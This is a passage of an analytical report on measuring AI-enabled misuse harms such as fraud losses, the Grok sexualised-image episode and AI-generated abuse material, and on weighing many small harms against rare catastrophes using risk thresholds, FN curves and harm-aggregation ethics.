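The fraud operation described earlier took $500 from each victim. Thefts this small are common but account for little of the money in the official data. Most older adults who reported a loss to the FTC in 2025 lost less than $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The mean loss was about $24,000, because 6 per cent of the reports (6,769) involved losses of at least $100,000. Those losses averaged roughly $310,000.

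Six-figure losses also account for most of the recent growth. Older adults reported losing $600 million in 2020 and $3 billion in 2025. Even if every dollar lost in 2020 had come from a six-figure case, such cases would still account for at least $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion increase. The money comes largely from people who lose their savings, often over weeks of conversation, rather than from millions of people who pay a fake parcel fee. An AI model could help with either kind of fraud, but a rise in the number of scam texts would not explain this increase.

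Surveys estimate total losses unreliably when a few victims account for most of the money. Suppose a survey asks 2,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to 260 million adults. Each respondent represents 130,000 people. If one of them wrongly reports a $100,000 loss, whether through a lie, a typo or a faulty memory, the national estimate rises by $13 billion. No opposite error can cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If the sample includes no one with a very large loss, the estimate will be far too low.

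Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made this criticism in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). Surveying more people helps less than one might expect, because a larger survey is also more likely to include an extreme answer. Checking the largest claims against bank records would help more.

The FBI's own total doesn't have this problem because it adds up reported losses without scaling them. A false claim of $100,000 raises the total by $100,000. FBI analysts also review complaints where appropriate and adjust the losses. But multiplying the total by 7.1 multiplies the false claims in it too.

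Double counting pushes the figures up as well. Some people file more than one complaint, and the FBI removes duplicates as far as it can. Recovery scams, in which criminals offer to retrieve money the victim has already lost to someone else, are a harder case. The FBI recorded $1.4 billion in losses to these scams in 2025, but warns that victims may have included what they lost in the first scam. Adding up the FBI's categories also counts some losses twice, because "Cryptocurrency", at $11.4 billion, and "AI Related" are labels for complaints already counted under investment fraud, extortion or another crime. Many complaints carry both labels.

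People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, more than two and a half times what the FTC recorded for the same age group. The figures may differ partly because only 46 per cent of the FTC's fraud reports included an age. The $4.7 billion gap is more than five times the FBI's entire figure for AI-related losses, so the disagreement between the agencies could easily obscure a moderate effect of AI on fraud.

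### The growth began before generative AI

The FBI's annual totals show no clear acceleration in losses after ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, although tools for cloning voices and generating realistic video spread widely over the following years. One might expect an acceleration if AI had caused most of the growth in fraud.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
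|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses more than doubled in the two years before language models were in common use, then took three years to double again. The pandemic, which moved much of daily life online, and the spread of cryptocurrency are plausible causes of the earlier rise.

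This doesn't show that AI had no effect, since the growth might have slowed much more without it. Estimating the effect from the totals requires assuming how losses would have grown without AI, and different assumptions give opposite answers. If losses had kept rising by the same number of dollars each year as between 2020 and 2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. The actual total was $1.4 billion higher, which would suggest that AI added to losses. If they had kept rising by the same percentage, they would have reached almost $40 billion, which would suggest that AI prevented $19 billion of fraud. Banks do use AI to detect suspicious payments, but neither estimate is credible.

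For now, any dollar figure for AI-caused fraud depends on an assumed percentage. If AI caused 1 per cent of the cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, it cost victims $177 million; if it caused 10 per cent, it cost them $1.8 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's multiplier for unreported fraud would raise these amounts to $1.3 billion and $12.6 billion. All four figures are possible, and there is no good basis in the complaints for choosing among them. Uncertainty about AI's share is at least as important as uncertainty about total losses, but it receives far less attention.

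### What data would isolate AI's share

Better complaint records would help only a little, because victims seldom know what tools a criminal used and can't know what the criminal would have done without them. Criminals, the police and AI companies have the most useful evidence.

When police raid a scam centre, they can seize chat logs, staff lists and accounts. Those records could show when the group began using an AI model, how many victims each worker handled before and after, and whether its income rose or only its wage bill fell. Researchers would need to compare the group with similar ones that adopted AI later or not at all, since fraud was growing anyway.

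When an AI company closes a fraud ring's accounts, it could help investigators track payments to the ring over the next few months. If the ring's income dropped and stayed down, the model had probably been enabling thefts that the ring could not otherwise commit. If the income hardly changed, the ring had replaced the model with human workers or another tool. One case would prove little, but several dozen, at different dates and with different kinds of fraud, would begin to show a pattern.

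Researchers could also compare countries by language, because early models wrote much better English than, say, Icelandic or Khmer. If fraud losses rose in each country soon after models became fluent in its language, but not in other countries at the same time, AI would be a likely cause. Countries would need to record losses in the same way for several years, preferably by surveying people and checking large claims against bank statements.

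Experiments can measure how much more persuasive a model makes each scam message. Researchers can send volunteers harmless imitation scams, some written by people and some by a model, and compare how many volunteers respond. This would not measure how many more messages criminals send because a model has made them easier to produce.

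## How can harassment and non-consensual imagery be counted?

Fraud losses can be measured in dollars, but when someone makes a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, usually no money changes hands and nobody dies. The harm is then zero on both scales the thresholds use, even if a million such pictures are made. California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries, but a few months of fear or depression may not qualify.

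Some cases do end in death. In financial sextortion, criminals typically persuade a teenage boy to send a nude picture and then demand money. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation, received 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025. It knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves because of this crime, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Many sextortion cases involve real pictures, but criminals also use AI to make fake ones when a child refuses to send any.

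### The Grok images

The best-measured episode of AI-made sexual imagery began in late December 2025 on the social network X. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had just gained a photo-editing feature. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how users could publicly ask it to "put her in a bikini". On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, fourteen times as many as in the previous nine.

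New York Times reporters used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images Grok posted, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over about eleven days and sorted them with an AI tool. It found 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. CCDH applied these rates to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

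If the sample was random, the estimate of three million has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and it could range from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

The definition affects the count much more than chance does. CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothing, and it did not look at what users had asked for. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures Grok generated from written descriptions. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves.

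Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, counted only non-consensual sexualised images and found roughly one a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its count conservative, and the surge was just beginning that day, so the number of non-consensual images over eleven days is probably well above the 16,000 its rate implies, though nobody has established how far above. Both counts omit images people made privately in Grok's own app.

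AI's role is much easier to establish here than in fraud, because a model made every image. The number of images also rose within days of Musk's post and fell sharply after 8 January, when X limited image creation to paying users. Some of the people who stopped may have moved to the many "nudify" apps, which remove clothing from photographs. But those apps were already available in November, which suggests that most users weren't determined to make such pictures.

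### Images, incidents, victims and perpetrators

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) recounts a case from October 2023 in which boys at a New Jersey high school used a nudify app to make fake pictures of more than 30 girls at their school. Suppose three boys made five pictures of each of 30 girls in one evening and sent them all to 100 classmates. That could accurately be reported as one incident, three perpetrators, 30 victims, 150 images or 15,000 copies.

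The number of images per victim varies widely. MrDeepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about eleven for each person. At the extreme, NCMEC has received pictures of one abused child more than 1.4 million times in 20 years. Nobody seems to have counted the women in the Grok images. The 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women if each appeared in eleven, or 900,000 if each appeared in two.

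A person can also be a victim when no image exists. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) includes threats to share intimate images in its definition of the abuse, and some people threaten to share fakes they have not made.

The number of victims is the most useful count for estimating expected harm, since it is people who suffer the distress. But it doesn't capture how widely an image spread, and a girl whose picture reached one boy is probably better off than a girl whose picture reached the whole school. The number of images is more useful to a company that wants to know whether its filters work.

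### Counts of child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has analysts assess each item. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025. Depending on the unit, the increase from 2024 was modest or enormous:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
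|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

The 14 per cent figure comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the data on reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the totals for the two years cover the same kinds of material, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. The type of material changed most, with realistic video rising from rare to more than two-fifths of the total. The IWF put 65 per cent of the videos in the most severe category under British law.

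The IWF counts only what its analysts find, so its figures are a minimum. Some AI-made material probably passes as real, since analysts often recognise a fake only because they know the victim it depicts. Even so, AI accounted for only 491 of the charity's reports in 2025, compared with 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

CCDH's estimate of 23,338 Grok images of children in eleven days is not comparable to the IWF's count for the whole year, though it is almost three times as large. The IWF confirmed each item as realistic sexual abuse, while CCDH extrapolated from a sample and included children in swimwear.

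NCMEC's total is far larger than either. It received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. But about three quarters of them came from companies that had scanned the data they meant to train their models on, as the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* makes clear:

| Reports linked to generative AI, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon, from scanning training data | 1.1 million |
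| Other companies, from training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users who tried to make it with an uploaded file and a written prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | Over 133,000 |

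Amazon had compared its training data with a database of known abuse images, which show real children. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that it had set its scanner to over-flag, which produced many false matches. The reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, describes how newspapers and a Senate press release cited these reports for six months as evidence of a flood of AI-made images.

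Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there were in fact very few reports of AI-generated material. NCMEC's later breakdown makes that look too optimistic. It includes more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, made or tried to make such material. Even without Amazon, the listed categories add up to about five times the 2024 total. But most of the 182,000 reports contain no prompt, so it's hard to tell what the user wanted. Some of the growth may also be due to companies reporting more thoroughly.

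Companies also fail to label much of the AI-made material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. A little over 275 children have been identified as direct victims.

### What surveys find

Surveys can reach victims who never report anything. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. UNICEF then applied each country's rate to the number of children online there. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25.

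Each child who says yes counts as one victim, so a single extreme answer can't distort this estimate as it can in a survey of fraud losses. Wrong answers are still a problem when the true rate is low. If 10 in 1,000 children are victims and another 10 say yes because they misunderstand the question, the estimate doubles. The estimate can also be too low, because children can report only the pictures they have heard about.

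Common Sense Media reports that 6 per cent of young people in a 2025 US survey by Thorn, a child-protection group, said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In Common Sense Media's own survey of 1,314 teenagers, 8 per cent had made AI-generated sexual content. The question also covered pictures of themselves and of fictional characters, so the figure doesn't measure how many had victimised somebody.

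*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that 2.2 per cent had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8 per cent had been perpetrators. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a newer survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, in which 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. If that rate holds for all adults in the three countries, more than ten million of them are perpetrators. The two surveys covered different countries, so the higher perpetrator rate in the newer one doesn't prove an increase.

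Harassment in words is harder to count because there may be no single file or message that an analyst could identify as abuse. Two hundred messages from a stranger may frighten someone out of her home, even if ten would only be a nuisance. In Incogni's *Survey* of 10,000 American women, conducted in January 2026 with the National Organization for Women, 27 per cent said they had experienced online harassment, which would be about 36 million women nationwide. Incogni has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that removes personal data from the internet. Its figure covers all online harassment, and as with fraud, the share caused by AI is unknown.

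### Three ways to measure severity

Even a perfect count of the victims of harassment and non-consensual imagery would not show how the harm to them compares with death or fraud. Economists and health researchers have three main ways of putting such different harms on one scale.

Some governments, including Britain's, estimate a unit cost for each type of crime, which is the average cost of one offence. They add up what people spend to prevent it, the physical and emotional harm to the victim, lost work, and the cost of police and courts, then multiply the total by the number of offences. Fake nude pictures are too new an offence to have a well-established unit cost, but it's possible to work backwards from the thresholds. The harm to UNICEF's 1.2 million children would reach $1 billion if the cost per child were about $830. A few sessions with a therapist and some hours of a teacher's and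 a police officer's time could easily cost that much. To reach $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's threshold, the cost per child would have to be about $167,000, which seems too high for a typical case.

These sums don't mean the abuse would legally count as a catastrophe, because the cases are separate incidents and distress is not property damage.

Another method is to ask what people would pay to avoid a risk. Suppose 1,000 parents would each pay $20 a year to reduce their child's chance of becoming a victim from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. Together they would pay $20,000 to prevent ten cases, which values each case at $2,000. This method counts fear as part of the harm, because parents whose children are never targeted would pay too. But rich parents can pay more than poor ones, and people answering hypothetical questions often give about the same amount for a small reduction in risk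 as for a large one.

Health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. An early death counts as one DALY for each year the person would otherwise have lived. For an illness, researchers multiply the number of cases by the duration in years and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The weights come from surveys in which people compare descriptions of different health problems, and they don't depend on anyone's income.

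### An illustrative sum in healthy years

The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study gave a mild depressive episode a disability weight of 0.159, as listed in *GBDs 2010 Disability Weights*. If a million people were victims of fake sexual images and a fifth of them suffered mild depression for three months, the loss would be 200,000 × 0.25 × 0.159, or 7,950 healthy years. If an attack killed a thousand people with 40 years left to live, the loss would be 40,000 years, about five times as much.

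The fifth and the three months are assumptions chosen for the example, and modest changes to them alter the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|
| A fifth of a million victims have mild depression for three months | 7,950 |
| The same, and everyone else has mild anxiety for three months (weight 0.03) | 13,950 |
| A fifth have moderate depression for three months (weight 0.406) | 20,300 |
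| A fifth have moderate depression for six months | 40,600 |
| A thousand people die 40 years early | 40,000 |

If one victim in 10,000 died by suicide and each lost 40 years of life, the hundred deaths would add 4,000 years to the total, 50% more than all the mild depression in the first row.

The weights are uncertain too. The study's range for mild depression is 0.107 to 0.223, which would put the first row between 5,350 and 11,150. But the choice between mild and moderate depression matters more, and so does the duration. Researchers can't determine severity or duration from the image counts or the prevalence surveys. They would need to follow victims for a year or more and compare them with similar people who weren't targeted, since some victims would have become depressed anyway.

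The thousand deaths in the table are also certain, whereas deaths from a rare catastrophe would have to be multiplied by its probability. The calculation assumes that a million short illnesses and a thousand deaths can be measured on the same scale and added together, which some philosophers dispute.

### What the sums leave out

A girl who is humiliated but doesn't become ill loses no healthy years in this calculation. The calculation also leaves out what happens to her at school afterwards. For example, a Louisiana middle school expelled a victim of AI-generated nude pictures for starting a fight with the boy she accused of making them.

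DALYs also don't count the harm to people who change their lives to avoid becoming victims. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67 per cent of American teenagers were at least somewhat worried that someone would make a sexual deepfake of them. Of those who worried, 23 per cent posted pictures of themselves less often and 9 per cent had deleted social media accounts, or about 15 and 6 per cent of all teenagers. Roughly as many had therefore deleted accounts out of caution as told Thorn that they had been direct victims. Deleting an account is a loss of freedom for the teenager, even if some parents might call it a benefit. For a politician or journalist, withdrawal could mean giving up part of her work.

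A total also does not show who is harmed. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the illegal AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025. In a sample of more than 20,000 Grok images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. In the survey that Hedrih describes, however, adults who had shared deepfakes more often reported sharing images of men than of women. These may have been jokes among friends, which would add to the number of incidents but perhaps little to the harm.

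The same number of lost healthy years can do more damage when the losses are concentrated in one group. Few people would change their behaviour if 8,000 lost years were spread at random across a country. But if the losses fall mostly on girls and on women in public life, other girls and women can see that they are likely targets, and some will stay silent or offline before anyone has made an image of them.

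## Can many small harms outweigh a rare catastrophe?

Many small incidents cause more expected harm than a catastrophe if the catastrophe is unlikely enough. The break-even probability is the yearly chance of catastrophe at which the two expected harms are equal.

Let N be the number of incidents in a year, s their average severity, and a the AI-caused share. The expected harm of the small incidents is N × s × a. A catastrophe of size S with a yearly probability p has an expected harm of p × S. The break-even probability is therefore:

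p = N × s × a / S

Because *a* leaves out harm that would have happened anyway, *p* should include only the extra chance of catastrophe that AI creates. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend stating such increases in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

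### Fraud against three catastrophes

Suppose AI caused all $893 million of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025. A $200 billion event, the low end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, would have the same expected annual loss if its probability were 0.45 per cent a year, or about once in 224 years. This break-even probability would be about 10 per cent a year under the implausible assumption that AI caused all $20.9 billion of the internet crime losses reported to the FBI.

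Comparing fraud with deaths requires putting a dollar value on a life. The table below uses $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, an attack that kills 5,000 people counts as $50 billion, and a pandemic that kills five million counts as $50 trillion.

| AI-caused losses in a year | Break-even for a $200 billion event | For 5,000 deaths | For 5 million deaths |
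|---|---|---|---|
| $89 million (a tenth of AI-related losses) | 0.045% | 0.18% | 1 in 560,000 |
| $209 million (1% of all reported losses) | 0.10% | 0.42% | 1 in 240,000 |
| $893 million (all AI-related losses) | 0.45% | 1.8% | 1 in 56,000 |
| $20.9 billion (all reported losses) | 10% | 42% | 1 in 2,400 |

AI-related fraud can cause almost as much financial loss in a year as the smallest catastrophes covered by California's SB 53, which sets a financial threshold of $1 billion. At an average loss of $40,000 each, about 25,000 frauds would reach that threshold, and the FBI recorded almost that many in 2025. An event that only just reached the threshold would have to happen in nine years out of ten to cause the same average annual loss.

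Even a very small increase in the risk of a pandemic can carry expected harm comparable to a year of reported AI-related fraud. Koessler and colleagues imagine a developer accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If one such acquisition in ten led to five million deaths, the expected harm would be 50 deaths, or $500 million at $10 million per death. That is more than half of all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in a year. Both probabilities are hypothetical.

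The FBI's figures probably understate fraud relative to a pandemic, because they cover only reported losses, mostly in the United States, while a pandemic would kill people everywhere. Applying the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier for unreported fraud raises the $893 million to $6.3 billion, and the break-even probability for a $200 billion event to about 3 per cent. On the other hand, stolen money can still be spent, whereas a power station that burns down is lost to everyone, so $1 billion of theft leaves the world richer than $1 billion of destruction, even if few people would count the thief's gain as a benefit to society.

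A company choosing between two safeguards also needs to know how much harm each would prevent. Suppose one would stop 5 per cent of the $893 million in fraud, while another, at the same cost, would halve the chance of the pandemic. The second would prevent more expected harm if the chance of the pandemic without it is above about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is a tenth of the probability at which fraud and the pandemic would do equal expected harm in total. Spending on the pandemic safeguard could therefore prevent more expected harm even if fraud does more in total.

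### How much of the harm comes from the largest events

Real harms come in every size between a $500 theft and a $200 billion attack. Whether the small ones make up most of the total depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, frequency falls slowly with size, so a few enormous events can account for much of the harm.

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. If the smallest incident has severity m, the probability that an incident exceeds a larger severity x is (m/x)^α. A larger exponent α makes large incidents rarer. Incidents ten times as large are ten times rarer when α is 1 and a hundred times rarer when α is 2.

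If α is above 1, the average severity is α × m / (α − 1). Incidents above a threshold T contribute a fraction (m/T)^(α−1) of that average. This fraction is the sum of severity times probability for those incidents, divided by the average.

The next table applies this to a minimum of $1,000 and a threshold of $1 billion, a million times as much. The last column assumes a million incidents a year, about the number of complaints the FBI receives.

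| α | Share of expected harm from incidents above $1 billion | Average time between such incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 50% | 2 years |
| 1.1 | 25% | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 6% | 16 years |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 1 million years |

With an exponent of 1.5, a framework that ignored incidents causing less than $1 billion in harm would miss 99.9 per cent of the expected harm. With an exponent of 1.1, the same framework would cover a quarter of the expected harm by preventing one incident in four million, which is very efficient. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average harm per incident is infinite in theory. In practice, the world's finite population and wealth limit the harm, but events near that limit would dominate the total.

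Whether small harms add up to more than catastrophes therefore depends partly on α, which nobody has measured for AI. The FTC's data on older adults allow a rough estimate for ordinary fraud. In a Pareto distribution, the incidents above any cut-off have an average severity of α/(α − 1) times the cut-off. Reported losses of at least $100,000 averaged about $310,000, or 3.1 times the cut-off, which gives an α of about 1.5.

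That seems to favour the small harms, but the estimate can't be extended to catastrophes. If it held at every size, about 1 per cent of the money in these six-figure losses would come from single thefts of more than $1 billion, and hardly any pensioner has that much money. The exponent for personal fraud mostly depends on how much people have saved, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from a pathogen, which spreads from one person to the next, or from an attack that disables a payment network used by thousands of banks.

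A few years without a catastrophe would not settle the question either. Even with an exponent of 1.1, there is about a 28 per cent chance that five years would pass without a billion-dollar incident, and an estimate of expected harm based only on those years would leave out a quarter of it.

### Limits at every severity

Regulators of chemical plants have long had to deal with both frequent small accidents and rare large ones. Many of them use a frequency–number curve, or FN curve, which plots how often accidents kill at least n people for every value of n. The regulator then draws a limit line that the curve should stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives its general form, with the slope written here as b to distinguish it from the Pareto exponent:

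frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C / n^b

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death. If b is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which engineers call a risk-neutral limit. If b is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. The Netherlands uses the stricter value of 2 for industrial installations, with C at 1 in 1,000 a year. Accidents that kill at least ten people should therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least a hundred at most once in ten million years.

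Two systems with the same expected harm can get different results under the stricter slope. In one of TU Delft's examples, the first system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a hundred. Both have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year. If C is 1 in 100 and the slope is 1, both systems just meet the limit. If the slope is 2, the first still meets it, but accidents in the second are a hundred times too frequent. The usual reason for the stricter slope is that the public is more averse to losing a thousand people in one explosion than in a thousand separate car accidents.

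Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, sets a much looser limit than the Dutch one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year at a single major site. The Dutch line allows 1 in 2.5 million for the same number of deaths. However, the British figure is the highest risk the regulator would ordinarily tolerate, while Dutch authorities may accept a risk above their line if they give reasons.

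HSE based its limit on the risk from a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable. It warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI misuse has even less in common with an accident at a chemical plant, because the people causing the harm intend it and can adapt to safeguards. An AI regulator could use the same form of limit but would need to set its own numbers.

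A limit line begins at one death, unlike the severity thresholds in most frontier safety frameworks. TU Delft describes a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, the cars cause one death in a century. If it sells ten million, they cause a hundred deaths a year, although each car is as safe as before. A threshold of 50 deaths in one accident would miss this increase, which would be caught by a limit on the frequency of single deaths.

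A regulator could draw a similar line for AI misuse, with dollars or victims on the horizontal axis. It might allow a certain number of thefts of $1,000 or more each year, far fewer of $1 million, and almost none of $1 billion. If the line measured deaths, a death after sexual blackmail would fall at the left end because it has one victim.

A steep limit line is especially hard to meet when harms are heavy-tailed. Suppose the number of deaths per accident follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, and accidents with at least one death happen exactly as often as a line with a slope of 2 allows. Accidents with at least 1,000 deaths would be about 2,000 times rarer, but they would have to be a million times rarer to stay within the limit. They would therefore happen about 500 times as often as the line allows.

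British rules also apply to risks below the intolerable level. In the middle region, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an operator must show that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Frontier safety frameworks generally impose no such duty for models below their capability thresholds. A duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution would cover some high-volume misuse without anyone having to prove that fraud does more harm than a pandemic.

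### The trouble with merging and splitting

The statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997 that limit lines can give inconsistent results. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) sets out the counter-example. On average, one system has an accident every ten years that kills ten people, and another has an accident every hundred years that kills a hundred. Both average one death a year and exactly meet a limit of 1/n.

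If we treat the two as a single system, the limit becomes 2/n. Accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year and the limit allows 0.2, so the combined system is at 55 per cent of its limit. Grouping them makes no one safer, yet an operator with two systems at the limit now appears to have room for more risk. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise average harm, which gives the same total however the systems are grouped.

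Grouping matters for AI misuse too, because romance scams, fake invoices and cloned voices could each stay within a separate limit while their total was unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe how American space regulators avoided this problem by replacing separate risk limits of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid that rates each possible event by its likelihood and severity. TU Delft notes that these matrices generally ignore the cumulative effect of several events.

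### Risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, which a capability threshold does not. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies adopt risk thresholds, which could set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity. Companies could then measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, to avoid spending heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one.

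Their proposal could in principle cover high-volume misuse. They focus on public safety and security but think the same tools would probably suit many other harms to society. They also mention the creation of a deepfake as an event that a severity scale could use. However, they think risk thresholds for developers may be especially justified when a single event causes large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain can be held responsible. Mass fraud does not meet the first condition.

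Industrial practice gives little guidance on where to set the numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. At $10 million per life, even the loosest of these limits allows an expected harm of only $10,000 a year. AI-related fraud reported to the FBI cost almost 90,000 times as much. The figures are not directly comparable because the limits often apply to one installation rather than a whole country. Still, regulators clearly demand far more protection from large accidents than expected harm alone would justify.

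The larger obstacle is that nobody can reliably estimate p for AI. Koessler and colleagues attribute this to the lack of past incidents, the poor understanding of how AI systems fail, and the fact that companies know their models while governments know more about attackers. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They also recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would help with both halves of the break-even calculation.

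Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse diverts attention from the hazards of current models. They include large-scale harm to society among the risks that could be intolerable, and their categories cover child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range rather than a clear line. For example, if estimates of p ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the range would extend well to either side of 1 in 56,000, the value at which the expected losses from a pandemic would equal the reported AI-related losses.

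### Whether small harms add up morally

All these calculations assume that enough small harms can equal one large harm. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends that assumption in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death.

He reaches this conclusion in small steps. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, and some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations. The comparisons continue down through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If each group is worse than the one before, the headaches at the end must be worse than the death at the beginning. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a step or deny that "worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

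Norcross also appeals to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, but most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. They accept extra deaths in exchange for a small convenience to a great many drivers. Norcross points out that not all the victims chose the risk by driving, since some are children and others die from pollution without being in a car.

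The $10 million value per life used above depends on similar reasoning. It is the sum of what many people would each pay to avoid a small risk of death, so anyone who uses it is already weighing many small sacrifices against a life.

Other philosophers think there are limits to this kind of addition. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what the technician suffers.

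Alex Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) defends a more precise version of this view, called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". It holds that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is close enough in size to be relevant. Under this principle, a health service may prevent a very large number of cases of paraplegia instead of saving one life, but it may not let one person die to prevent headaches, no matter how many.

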